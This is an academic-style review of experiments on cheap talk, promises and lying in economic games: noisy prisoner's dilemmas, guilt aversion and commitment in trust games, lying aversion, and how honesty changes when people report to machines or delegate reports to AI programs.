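A player who appears to defect can claim it was an accident, but the claim may be false. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, tested what happens when players can send only such claims. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players saw the move the computer carried out, but not the one their partner had chosen. In half of the sessions, each player had to send one of two messages with every choice, "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). The computer never altered these messages, and players could lie.

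A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 4 points in the high-return game or 3 in the low-return game. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.875. If players can see only the moves carried out, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when this probability is at least 0.70 in the high-return game and 0.91 in the low-return game, so selfish players could cooperate this way only in the high-return game. If players could see each other's intentions, the thresholds would fall to 0.50 and 0.67, and cooperation would be possible in both games.

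Honest messages would reveal those intentions, so they could make cooperation possible in the low-return game. But a player who deliberately defected would like the partner to think it was an accident. The messages could help only if enough players were honest anyway.

| | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation without messages | 47% | 39% |
| First-round cooperation with messages | 60% | 28% |
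| Cooperation in all rounds without messages | 33% | 25% |
| Cooperation in all rounds with messages | 44% | 21% |
| Messages that matched the sender's choice | 78% | 68% |

Most messages were honest in both games, though almost every player lied at least once. Nearly all the lies came from players who had defected and said they had cooperated. Defectors admitted defecting about 60 per cent of the time, but fewer than half admitted it the first time they defected.

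Players in the high-return game were influenced by their partners' messages but did not always believe them. When a partner cooperated in one round, then appeared to defect in the next but claimed to have cooperated, 52 per cent of players cooperated in the following round. Only 32 per cent did so when the partner admitted defecting. When the partner had appeared to defect in two consecutive rounds and claimed both times to have cooperated, 16 per cent cooperated.

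Among players who appeared to defect but claimed to have cooperated, only 24 per cent were telling the truth in the high-return game and 8 per cent in the low-return game. Most messages can be honest even when most of these excuses are false, because accidental defections are rare and deliberate ones are common.

In the high-return game, believing such excuses still did not lower players' earnings on average. Players who opened every supergame by cooperating and saying so were more forgiving than others. Against partners whose first-round excuse was false, they earned 0.18 points a round less than most other players did, and against partners whose excuse was true, they earned 0.30 more. There were 33 false excuses and 20 true ones, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out. These players also did well against partners who cooperated from the start, and they earned 0.99 points a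 round overall, compared with 0.87 for players who varied their opening.

In the low-return game, players who lied earned more points. The 14 per cent who always started by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the others.

### Why talk might reduce cooperation

Cooperation fell in the low-return game when players could send messages, so they were not simply ignoring them. In theory they could have, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and players ignore them, so worthless messages need not do any harm. Arechar and colleagues suggest that claims nobody has good reason to believe may make players more suspicious of each other.

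The evidence for an actual fall is fairly weak. The drop from 39 to 28 per cent in the first round was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.063), and the difference over all rounds could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.313). The evidence that messages failed to help in the low-return game is stronger. Talk may also have done harm in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011), where strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase efficient play, and some reduced it. This result and the wide range of effects that Jin and colleagues found make it likely that talk sometimes lowers cooperation.

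The Nottingham result also seems to contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that talk helps more when interests conflict more. On Jin and colleagues' measure, the high-return game scores 0.33 and the low-return game 0.20, so messages failed in the game with more conflict. The kind of message may explain the difference. Players in Nottingham chose their move and message on the same screen, so they couldn't propose a plan or make an agreement by message before the first move. They could only tell their partner what they had just chosen. In the discussions that Dawes and colleagues studied, people could make commitments before they chose.

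For the same reason, no message from the current partner could have caused the rise in first-round cooperation in the high-return game. Players may have been more willing to start cooperating because they expected to be able to explain an accident later. Andres found that people who could talk before a repeated game thought their partner more likely to cooperate, but those people had already spoken to their partner.

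### Free conversation and fixed messages

Direct comparisons also suggest that free conversation helps cooperation more than a choice between fixed messages. Arechar and colleagues describe a ten-round public goods experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman in which typed chat raised contributions almost as much as meeting face to face, while messages containing only numbers had no effect. Dvorak and Fehrler cite work by Cooper and Kühn that found more cooperation with free chat than with fixed messages in the same kind of game. Much of the advantage of talking face to face may therefore come from being able to say what one likes, although Balliet's averages still favour face-to-face discussion over written messages.

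Free chat lets people ask questions, settle on a plan and clear up misunderstandings. They also use it for small talk, which appeared in 58 to 82 per cent of the texts written before the first round in Konstanz. This may have made people friendlier, but in Dawes and colleagues' study, groups that discussed an unrelated topic did not cooperate more. Fixed messages can still be very effective when the players' interests are close, as in Charness's stag hunt.

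The form of the messages may also affect whether letting people talk again after a betrayal is harmful. Andersson and Wengström used fixed messages in a two-stage game and found that messages before play were more effective, and cooperation slightly higher, when players could not talk again between the stages. Cooper and Kühn also studied two-stage games but found no fall in cooperation where renegotiation theory predicted one. In Konstanz, where pairs could chat freely before every round, cooperation stayed high.

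## Why people keep promises

In the one-shot trust game, B can promise to roll and then take the $14 instead, and A can neither detect nor punish this. Many Bs keep their promise anyway. Economists have two main explanations. One is *guilt aversion*, which means that B dislikes giving A less than B believes A expects, and a promise raises what A expects. The other is a *commitment preference*, which means that B dislikes breaking their word, whatever A expects.

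Guilt aversion and a commitment preference can lead to different choices. Suppose A replies to B's promise, "I don't believe you, but I'll take the risk." A guilt-averse B can now keep the $14 with little guilt, because A expected so little. If B has a commitment preference, B still has a reason to keep the promise, having given their word.

### The two explanations as conditions

Charness and Dufwenberg express guilt aversion as a condition for rolling. Let *τ* be B's second-order belief, which here is B's estimate of the probability that A gives to B rolling. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks that A expects 10*τ* dollars. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, which is 10*τ* dollars less than A expected. B's guilt is proportional to this shortfall, and *γ* measures how sensitive B is to guilt. Keeping the $14 is then worth 14 − 10*γτ* to B, while rolling is worth 10, so B rolls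 if

14 − 10*γτ* < 10

or, equivalently, if *γτ* is above 0.4.

A B with *γ* = 0.6 keeps the money if *τ* is 0.5, because keeping it is worth 14 − 3 = 11. If a promise raises *τ* to 0.8, keeping the money is worth only 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, so B rolls. The promise would not change the choice of a B with *γ* below 0.5, who would keep the money in both cases, or a B with *γ* above 0.8, who would roll in both.

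A promise can become credible in this way even though making it costs B nothing. If A believes the promise and B knows this, B would feel guilty about letting A down and so has a reason to roll. But if A ignores promises and B knows it, making one adds nothing to B's guilt, so B can keep the money and confirm A's disbelief.

The commitment preference leads to a simpler condition. Let *c* be B's cost, in dollars, of breaking a promise. Keeping the money after promising to roll is worth 14 − *c*, so B rolls if *c* is above 4, whatever the value of *τ*. A smaller *c* may be enough if B already cares about A. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, give the example of someone who would roll without any promise for $11 but not for $10. A cost of just over $1 would change this person's choice.

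Some other motives for generosity don't explain why a promise would matter. If B wants a fair division, a message shouldn't affect B's choice, because B knows how each choice divides the money without it. If B wants to repay kindness, B should be less willing to roll when A believes the promise, because A then expects choosing In to give B $10 rather than $14, which makes choosing In less generous.

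### Promises in the trust game

In Charness and Dufwenberg's first experiment, each B chose whether to roll before learning whether A had chosen In. The As guessed what proportion of Bs would roll, and each B then guessed the average guess of the As who chose In. B's guess was the measure of *τ*. The table shows what the 42 to 49 pairs in each condition did.

| Payoff for Out | Messages | A chose In | B rolled | Both |
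|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | None | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 each | From B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $7 each | None | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 each | From B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B increased trust and trustworthiness with both payoffs. When A wrote to B instead, 39 per cent of Bs rolled, no more than without messages.

In the two conditions where B players could write a message, 79 per cent of those who made a promise rolled, compared with 33 per cent of those who did not. Among A players, 79 per cent chose In after receiving a promise, compared with 37 per cent of those who received none. But promises did not always predict what B players did. One wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" and then kept the $14. Other researchers later gave the same sentence to a robot. Another B player wrote mostly about having laundry to do, made no promise and chose to roll.

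The players' beliefs are consistent with guilt aversion. When Out paid $5, messages raised the As' average estimate of the chance that B would roll from 41 to 59 per cent, and the Bs' average guess of that estimate from 46 to 64 per cent. In every condition, Bs who rolled guessed higher on average than Bs who did not. When B could send messages and Out paid $5, the average guess was 73 per cent among Bs who rolled and 45 per cent among those who did not.

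However, the choice may have shaped the belief, as seems to have happened in Dawes and colleagues' groups. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that their experiment cannot rule this out.

The difference in beliefs also looks too small to explain the difference in behaviour. Bs who made a promise guessed 63 per cent on average, and the others guessed 55. By the condition above, a B who guesses 55 per cent rolls if *γ* is above 0.73, and a B who guesses 63 per cent rolls if *γ* is above 0.63. The rise in *τ* would therefore change the choices only of Bs whose *γ* lies between those two values, yet promisers were more than twice as likely to roll. But the measure may understate the true difference in beliefs, because Bs were guessing about all the As who chose In rather than the A who had read their message.

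Bs might also have kept their promises because the experimenters could see what they wrote and then did. Deck and colleagues tested this in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* with a double-blind procedure, meant to stop the experimenters from linking choices to people. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Switching partners

When B promises A something, B both takes on a commitment and raises A's expectations. To separate these effects, Vanberg (2008, *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*) paired some people with a stranger who had received a promise from someone else.

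His 192 participants, students in Jena, played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. In each round, two people each sent the other two short messages before knowing which of them the computer would pick to decide. The person picked could keep €14, which left the other with nothing, or take €10 and roll the die for the other. Most participants used their messages to promise to roll if picked. The recipient had no choice between In and Out.

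Before the decision, the computer switched the recipients in half of the pairs. Decision makers knew whether this had happened and could read their new recipient's earlier conversation. Recipients knew there was a 50 per cent chance of a switch, but not whether they had been switched. Someone who had received a promise would therefore expect the same whether or not a switch had occurred, and the decision maker knew this. Under guilt aversion, promisers should roll as often for a stranger who had received a promise from someone else as for their own partner, while under the commitment preference they should roll more often for their own partner.

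These results are for decision makers who had made a promise. A second-order belief of 1 means they thought the recipient was certain they would roll.

| Recipient | Average second-order belief | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A stranger with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A stranger without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Promisers thought that their own partner expected about as much as a stranger who had received a promise, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Yet they rolled much more often for their own partner. They also thought that strangers with a promise expected more than strangers without one, but this made almost no difference to how often they rolled. Both comparisons count against guilt aversion, which predicts that people roll more often when they think the other person expects more.

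Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. He did not deny that they do so to avoid guilt, but saw the disagreement as being over whether the guilt comes from disappointing an expectation or failing to meet an obligation. He also found that decision makers were more likely to roll when they believed their partner had a higher expectation that they would, even after controlling for promises and partner switches. This could reflect guilt aversion, or people's choices may have shaped their beliefs.

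### Expectations created by one's own promise

Decision makers in the Jena experiment had not created the expectations of the strangers they disappointed. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) suggest in *Promises and expectations* that people may feel responsible only for expectations that rest on their own promise. They tested this by varying what the recipient could expect while leaving the promise between the two people intact.

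The 280 participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A speaker sent a free-form message, and the recipient could then end the game with $2 each or continue. If the game continued, the computer picked a reliable or an unreliable device. The speaker had a five-in-six chance of being able to give the recipient money with the reliable device and a one-in-six chance with the unreliable one. A speaker who was able to give had $14 and could choose any amount up to $12 for the recipient, which cost the speaker a third of that amount.

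Both people knew which device the computer had picked, but the recipient did not know whether the speaker was able to give. A recipient who fully believed a promise to give $12 would therefore expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The speaker promised before the computer picked a device, so the commitment was the same in both cases.

When they could give, speakers who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference is statistically significant, so expectations affect whether people keep promises, but the effect is small. Promisers thought recipients expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, so a fall of almost $6 in what they thought was expected of them reduced their giving by only 60 cents.

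Among speakers who had made no promise, the amounts given did not differ significantly between the two devices. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose *conditional* guilt aversion, in which a person cares about another's expectations only after making a promise. The evidence that a promise is necessary is weaker, because the device had a significantly larger effect after a promise than after silence, but not significantly larger than after a message without a promise. People who make promises may also already be more prone to guilt. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated guilt aversion for 104 speakers and found none in just under half, while about a quarter gave enough to avoid guilt entirely.

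The two motives can also work together. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) identified three reasons why people keep promises, including a sense of duty that does not depend on what the other person expects.

### One-sided promises and agreements

Dufwenberg later worked on an experiment in Rome that added partner switching to the original trust game. Only B could send a message, and A read it before choosing In or Out. The computer then switched As with a 50 per cent probability, and only the Bs learned whether it had. The 226 participants played ten rounds.

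The results were the opposite of Vanberg's. Bs who had made a promise rolled 74 per cent of the time for the A they had promised and 70 per cent of the time for a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rolled 59 per cent of the time for a stranger who had received no promise. Their second-order beliefs followed the same pattern, at 70, 67 and 54 per cent.

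The results may differ because a promise in Jena was usually part of an exchange. Either person might end up making the decision, so each had something to ask for and something to offer. "I'll roll if you will" followed by "OK" is close to an agreement, and people may honour agreements whatever the other side expects. In Rome, A had nothing to promise in return. A further experiment with Vanberg's game, in which the chance of a switch was 25 or 75 per cent, again supported the commitment preference, which suggests that the difference comes from the kind of game or conversation.

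The researchers in Rome offered this explanation after seeing their results, and the experiments differed in other ways. In Rome, each B made a choice that affected an A who had already taken a risk by choosing In, while the recipients in Jena had not chosen anything. Some Bs may have wanted to reward that trust, whoever had made the promise. If agreements do influence people in their own right, that would help explain why talk worked so well in Konstanz, where explicit promises were rare.

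### Do promises change behaviour or reveal character?

Trustworthy people may simply make more promises. In that case, A could learn something useful about B from a promise even if making it had no effect on what B does.

In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) studied promises that nobody received. In Tilburg, 108 participants in the role of B each wrote a message to an A, knowing it had a 50 per cent chance of being delivered. If the message was not delivered, A got an empty sheet, and B learned this before deciding whether to roll.

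| Bs who rolled | Message delivered | Message not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| B had written a promise | 59% | 39% |
| B had not written a promise | 45% | 11% |

When player B's message was not delivered, a promise in it could not raise player A's expectations. Bs who had written a promise were still more likely to cooperate than Bs who had written something else. Ismayilov and Potters first took this as evidence of a commitment preference, meaning a preference for keeping one's word. In a revised version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), they added a control group that could send messages but not promises. Average cooperation was no lower in this group than when promises were allowed, and they concluded that promises do not make people more trustworthy.

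Delivery also mattered when the sheet contained no promise. Among Bs who left their sheet blank, four of seven rolled when it was delivered, compared with none of seven when it was not. These samples are tiny, but even slight contact with A may make B more generous.

Much of the difference in how often promisers and other Bs rolled in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment could therefore come from the kind of people who chose to promise. This would not explain why more Bs rolled when messages were possible, since the same kind of students took part in both conditions. But the contact itself, rather than the promises, might have caused that increase.

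Vanberg's experiment is harder to explain by either the promisers' character or contact between partners. The computer decided at random which promisers would face a stranger, so those who kept their partner should have been as trustworthy by nature as those who didn't. Contact alone doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because decision makers who had chatted without making a promise rolled 52 per cent of the time for their own partner and about 55 per cent for a stranger. The comparison is rough, since only 75 of the decisions for an original partner came from people who had made no promise, but it suggests that the promise itself made the difference.

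Promises also seem to work outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* describes an experiment at a cafeteria in which German students received €4. Of those who promised to pay back at least half, 63 per cent did so, although breaking the promise carried no foreseeable penalty. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22 per cent paid any back.

### Bare promises

In their second experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg gave each B a blank sheet of paper and one reading "I promise to choose Roll", and B put one of the two in an envelope for A. They compared the results with those of their earlier participants in the version of the game where Out paid each player $5.

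| | No messages | Bare promise or blank sheet | Free-form messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose In | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| B rolled | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| A chose In after a promise | – | 56% | 92% |
| B rolled after making a promise | – | 61% | 75% |

The bare promise did not make A players more trusting. Those who received one put the chance that B would choose Roll at 50 per cent on average, compared with 66 per cent after a promise in B's own words. Charness and Dufwenberg see this as support for guilt aversion. If A doesn't take a printed sentence seriously and B knows it, the promise creates little expectation for B to disappoint. If B instead disliked breaking any promise equally, the wording should make no difference.

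The Bs' behaviour supports this argument less. They kept 61 per cent of bare promises and 75 per cent of promises in their own words, and with so few people this difference could be due to chance. The As may also have had a simpler reason for ignoring the printed sheet. It took no thought to send, and 85 per cent of Bs sent it, so it revealed little about the sender, whereas only 57 per cent of those who could write freely made a promise. The printed instructions also included a statement that the bare promise was not binding. The earlier instructions did not, although the experimenters usually said so aloud.

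Asking for a promise may also weaken it. Ismayilov and Potters (2017) found that promises requested by a third party increased cooperation less than promises people volunteered.

But promises with fixed wording can increase cooperation when both sides make them. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (Grubiak, 2025), one person chose between saying "I don't want to commit myself to anything" and promising to do their best to choose £6 each if the other promised the same. The other person then chose between similar replies. The selfish alternative was to keep £10 and leave the partner with nothing. In three quarters of pairs, both people made the promise. When nobody had an excuse for a selfish outcome, 59 per cent of participants who could send messages chose the equal division, compared with 21 per cent of those who could not. This fits the idea that people feel bound by an agreement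 even if neither of them wrote the words.

### Being seen to break a promise

Grubiak also tested whether people keep promises to avoid being seen to break them. Participants had to finish a short counting task before they could choose how to divide the money. If the computer cut them off first, it chose one of the two divisions at random. Some participants had five minutes, far more than they needed, so a partner who received nothing would know the participant had chosen that. For others, the cut-off could come at any second, so the partner could not tell whether the participant or the computer had made the choice. Participants learned which rule applied only after the messages.

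Among pairs who had exchanged promises, people broke 24 per cent of them when they had no excuse and 51 per cent when they had one. Some had evidently kept their word for the sake of appearances, but about half kept it even when they had an excuse. Bs in the original trust game always had an excuse too, because they could blame the die.

### A promise to a machine

Suppose that a person plays B and promises a chatbot that they will roll. Under guilt aversion, the person's choice depends on both what they think the chatbot expects and how much they would mind letting it down. If the program calculates an 80 per cent chance that the person will roll, and the person knows this, *τ* is 0.8, as it could be with a human partner. But the person may think that a program cannot be disappointed when its forecast is wrong.

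People may therefore be less sensitive to guilt with a machine. Someone with *γ* = 0.6 towards people would roll for a human who thought there was an 80 per cent chance of it. If the same person had *γ* = 0.3 towards machines, keeping the $14 would be worth at least 14 − 3 = 11 even if the chatbot were certain of a roll, so no promise could create enough guilt to make them roll. If the chatbot's winnings went to a human, the person might feel guilty towards that human, provided they thought the human was expecting the money.

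Whether people who dislike breaking their word would keep a promise to a chatbot depends on why they dislike it. If they want their actions to match their statements, a promise to a chatbot should bind them as much as any other. If they feel they owe something to whoever they promised, it should bind them only if they think they can owe a machine something. Vanberg's results favour the second explanation, since people who had made a promise were no more likely than others to cooperate with a stranger. But they may have understood their promise as applying only to the person they had been talking to, which would also fit the first explanation.

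A promise made to a chatbot in private is partly comparable to an undelivered promise, because no other person hears either. In Tilburg, Bs kept 39 per cent of undelivered promises and 59 per cent of delivered ones. *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping* also reports that people feel less strongly bound by a promise that the other person did not receive. But a chatbot can answer a promise and act on it, which cannot happen when a promise is undelivered. If people feel bound by agreements, a chatbot that replies "Then I'll choose In" may create a stronger obligation than a human who receives the promise in silence.

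Concern for appearances gives a person little reason to keep a promise to a chatbot if nobody will read the conversation, and more reason if the chatbot's owner will. To separate this motive from the others, an experimenter could keep the conversation private and vary only how likely the chatbot says, after the promise, that the person is to keep it. A guilt-averse person who minds letting the chatbot down should keep the promise more often when this forecast is high, while the forecast should make no difference to someone who simply dislikes breaking their word.

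## Aversion to lying, and lies told to machines

A seller who scored 40 on a test and says "my score is 80" has lied, whatever happens next. A promise is about something the speaker has yet to do, so a speaker can break one without having lied. For example, Player B in the trust game can sincerely say "I will roll", then change their mind and keep the $14.

The line between lying and breaking a promise is less clear if B never meant to roll. The promise then misinforms A about B's current intention, so B has lied even before breaking it. If B changes course and rolls, B has lied but kept the promise. Experimenters can rarely tell these cases apart, because they see the message and the move but not the intention. Charness's stag hunt in Barcelona is an exception. When senders chose their move before writing, a false announcement was certainly a lie.

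Most experiments on lying avoid the problem by having people make claims about facts.

### The gain from a lie and the harm it does

In an experiment by Uri Gneezy (2005), a sender told a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. Only the sender knew what the options paid. The receiver then picked one, and about 80 per cent of receivers followed the recommendation. Option B always paid the sender more and the receiver less, so recommending it was a lie. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) gives the results. The last column is for other participants, who chose between the same options directly and did not need to lie.

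| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | Chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Fewer people lied to get option B than chose it directly, so some people who wanted it must have been unwilling to lie for it. If the two groups were alike, about 55, 40 and 57 per cent of the people who wanted B were willing to lie. Concern about the receiver's $10 also made people less likely to choose B directly, so it explains part of the drop in lying from 36 to 17 per cent.

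In the simplest model of lying aversion, each person has a cost of lying, *c*, and lies when their gain is larger than *c*. This model alone cannot explain these results, because the sender gained $1 in both of the first two rows, but twice as many people lied in the first.

Battigalli and colleagues show that guilt about disappointing the receiver would produce the right order of lying rates. Suppose the sender thinks the receiver is equally likely to expect any amount from nothing to $20. A payment of *x* dollars then falls short of the receiver's expectation by (20 − *x*)²/40 dollars on average, which is $5.63 at $5, $4.90 at $6 and $0.63 at $15. Lying adds about $0.73 of disappointment in the first row and $5 in the other two. If *γ* is the sender's sensitivity to guilt, the sender lies when *γ* is below 1.38 in the first row, 0.2 in the second and 2 in the third, so lies should be rarest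 in the second row and most common in the third.

Guilt also explains why some lies don't seem to bother the people who tell them. Battigalli and colleagues quote the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who says he never lies outside poker but lied to an opponent after a hand about the cards he had held. Poker players do not expect the truth about their opponents' cards, so the lie disappointed nobody. But Battigalli and colleagues accept that guilt is not the whole explanation, since many people avoid lying even when a lie would leave everyone better off.

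### Being honest and looking honest

Researchers often use a private die roll or coin toss to study people's dislike of lying when there is no receiver to worry about. Participants report the result and earn more for some reports than for others. Nobody can tell whether an individual lied, but the odds show what a group of honest people would report. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

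On their scale, 0 means that a group earned what honest reports would have paid, and 1 means that everybody claimed the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 for a one and up to $6 for a six, honest people would average $3.50, people who always claimed a six would get $6, and a group at 0.234 would average about $4.09 each. Stakes made little difference, even though the most that people could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. People also behaved much the same whether the money came from the experimenter, as it did in most of these studies, or from another participant, as it did in a dozen or so.

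Some people also lied, but by less than they could have. In studies with six possible results, participants reported the second-best result more often than expected by chance, perhaps because it looked less suspicious than the best one.

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to test three kinds of explanation for why people avoid lying. These were that people dislike lying itself, that they care about their reputation, and that they want to behave as others do. In one experiment, participants drew from an urn with two possible results, one of which paid more. When the chance of drawing the better result rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of liars among people who drew the worse result rose by almost 30 percentage points.

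Concern for reputation can explain this, but a direct aversion to lying cannot, because a false report is equally false whatever the odds. Suppose a third of the people with the worse result lie. When the better result has a 10 per cent chance, 30 of every 40 people who claim it are lying. When it has a 60 per cent chance, only about 13 of every 73 are, so a liar's claim looks much less suspicious.

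People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could look up the true result. But changing what participants believed about other people's reports barely changed their own, which counts against the third explanation. Reputation alone doesn't explain the results either, because in many cases it predicts that everybody will give the same report, and this never happened in the 90 studies.

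Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered survived, and both combine a dislike of lying with a wish to appear honest. In a simple version, a person who reports a result worth *r* values it at

*r* − *c* − *kΛ*

where *c* applies only if the report is false, *Λ* is the share of people making that report who are lying, and *k* measures how much the person minds being suspected. An honest person who draws the best result pays the second cost as well, since others may suspect them.

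### Lies to a buyer

Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, studied a market in which a lie could hurt the listener. Their 278 participants, students in Stockholm, took a test scored from 1 to 100. A seller earned 50 kronor, about $7, if a buyer offered a contract. A buyer who offered no contract kept 50 kronor, while one who offered a contract got 100 if the seller had scored above 70 and nothing otherwise. About 70 per cent of sellers scored below the cut-off and so had a reason to lie.

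Sellers could write what they liked in some sessions, but in others they could only fill in a number in a ready-made sentence or stay silent.

| Message available | Low scorers who lied | Participants' guess | Contracts that were with a high scorer | Buyer's average earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% | 42.50 |
| "My score is X" | 77% | 79% | 39% | 47.50 |
| "I solemnly promise that my score is X" | 64% | 70% | 42% | 47.50 |
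| Free text | 40% | 68% | 55% | 51.92 |

The "promise" in the third row is an assurance about a fact, because the seller has nothing left to do. It may have discouraged some lies, but the difference between 77 and 64 per cent could be due to chance. Free text had a clearer effect. Lundquist and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to lie in their own words, or that a ready-made false sentence may look like an invitation to use it.

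Low scorers were somewhat more likely to lie when they needed only a small exaggeration to reach the cut-off. They were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to lie for each extra point on the test. The effect was weaker after controlling for sex and for whether people studied at the Stockholm School of Economics, and it did not appear among that school's students. People with low scores may also differ from others in how readily they lie.

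A fairly small *c* would have stopped these sellers from lying. Across the three kinds of message, sellers who claimed a score above 70 got a contract 39 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for those who stayed silent. A lie therefore gained a seller an average of about 13 kronor (less than $2).

### When believing pays

A buyer in this market gains 50 kronor by trusting a high scorer and loses 50 by trusting a low one, so believing a claim pays if it is true more than half the time. Of 100 sellers, suppose that all 30 high scorers state their score and a share *q* of the 70 low scorers falsely claim to be above 70. The chance that a claim is true is

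30 / (30 + 70*q*)

which is above one half when *q* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At the rates in the table, a claim would be true 36 per cent of the time with the plain sentence, 40 per cent with the solemn promise and 52 per cent with free text. Only free text made claims worth believing, and it was also the only condition in which buyers earned more on average than the 50 kronor they could have had by refusing every contract.

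Buyers who read free text could have believed more of it. Participants guessed that 68 per cent of low scorers would lie, and at that rate a claim would be true only 39 per cent of the time. Honest sellers therefore lost some contracts because buyers were too suspicious.

However, trusting buyers also make lying more profitable. If buyers believed every claim, a lie would gain a seller the full 50 kronor. Suppose *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 200 kronor. A quarter of the low scorers would then lie, and buyers would gain on 30 of every 100 sellers and lose on 17.5, an average profit of 6.25 kronor per seller. With *c* spread evenly between 0 and 100, half of the low scorers would lie, and buyers who believed every claim would lose money. They would break even by accepting six claims in seven, because a lie would then gain about 43 kronor on average and only 43 per cent of low scorers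 would lie.

These results depend on how costly people find it to lie, and that may change when the listener is a machine.

### Lying to a machine

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked people in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each successful toss earned 2 Swiss francs. Some participants reported to a person, by voice call or typed chat, while others filled in a web form or answered a recording of the experimenter's voice. The researchers used the average results to estimate how often people reported an unsuccessful toss as successful.

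| How participants reported | Unsuccessful tosses reported as successful |
|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 7.6% |
| Typed chat with a person | 11.8% |
| Recorded voice | 20.2% |
| Web form | 23.4% |

People cheated two to three times as much with a machine as with a person, and giving the machine a human voice made little difference. Even with a machine, they honestly reported more than three quarters of their unsuccessful tosses, so most of the aversion to lying remained.

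The part of people's aversion to lying that disappeared with machines seems to be the wish to look honest. Of the participants who reported to a machine, 21 per cent claimed eight or more successes, compared with 8 per cent of those who reported to a person and the 5.5 per cent that honest reports would produce. Claims of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both cases. The experimenters knew the participants' names in every condition, so reporting to a machine did not make anyone more anonymous and only spared people from lying to someone who was listening.

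In a second experiment, participants completed one round of coin tosses under identical conditions and then chose between a call and the web form for another round. About half chose each. People who had reported more successes in the first round were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points per success. Anyone who offers both channels should therefore expect more of the liars to use the form.

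Maréchal and colleagues collected the data for the first experiment in 2013 and 2014, and neither the form nor the recording could hold a conversation. In a newer experiment, *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) had people report a private random draw to a chatbot or a person, and varied how strongly each signalled agency. These signals made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot. But unlike in Zurich, people were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a human, so they do not always lie more when no human is listening.

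Studies also disagree about whether making a machine more humanlike reduces unethical behaviour towards it. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that humanlike features did, whereas the recorded voice in Zurich did not. What people think the machine understands may matter more than how it sounds. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than when alone, as long as it signalled awareness of the situation, even if it could not intervene.

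In the study's own experiment, auditors could catch and punish liars. When participants knew the rules for checking reports, they lied by about as much to a machine as to a human. When the rules were ambiguous, they lied by more to a machine than to a human, and more of them either told the full truth or claimed the maximum.

In the Zurich study, participants who lied took money from the research budget. People might feel differently about lying to a chatbot that plays for its owner, or to one whose winnings go to nobody.

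### Lying through a machine

People can also have a machine lie for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people either report ten die rolls themselves or delegate the reports to a program. Each roll paid 1 to 6 cents, depending on the number reported. Some participants specified what the program should report for each number rolled, some chose a set of example reports to train it on, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

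About 95 per cent of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who delegated using explicit rules, 50 per cent using examples and 15 per cent using the dial. In a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate, those who did behaved almost identically.

Someone who turns a dial towards profit does not have to state a falsehood or decide which one the machine should tell. In the simple model, the person gains from the lie while avoiding much of *c*, so a listener would lose the protection that *c* provides. If low scorers in Stockholm had lied at the rates that Köbis and colleagues found, a claim to be above 70 would have been true 63 per cent of the time with explicit rules, 46 per cent with examples and 34 per cent with the dial. Buyers should have believed the claim only with explicit rules. The comparison is rough because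 the false die reports in the study by Köbis and colleagues did not hurt a buyer.

Language models let people give the same written instructions to a machine as to another person. In the die task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a second task, participants reported earnings that were subject to a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

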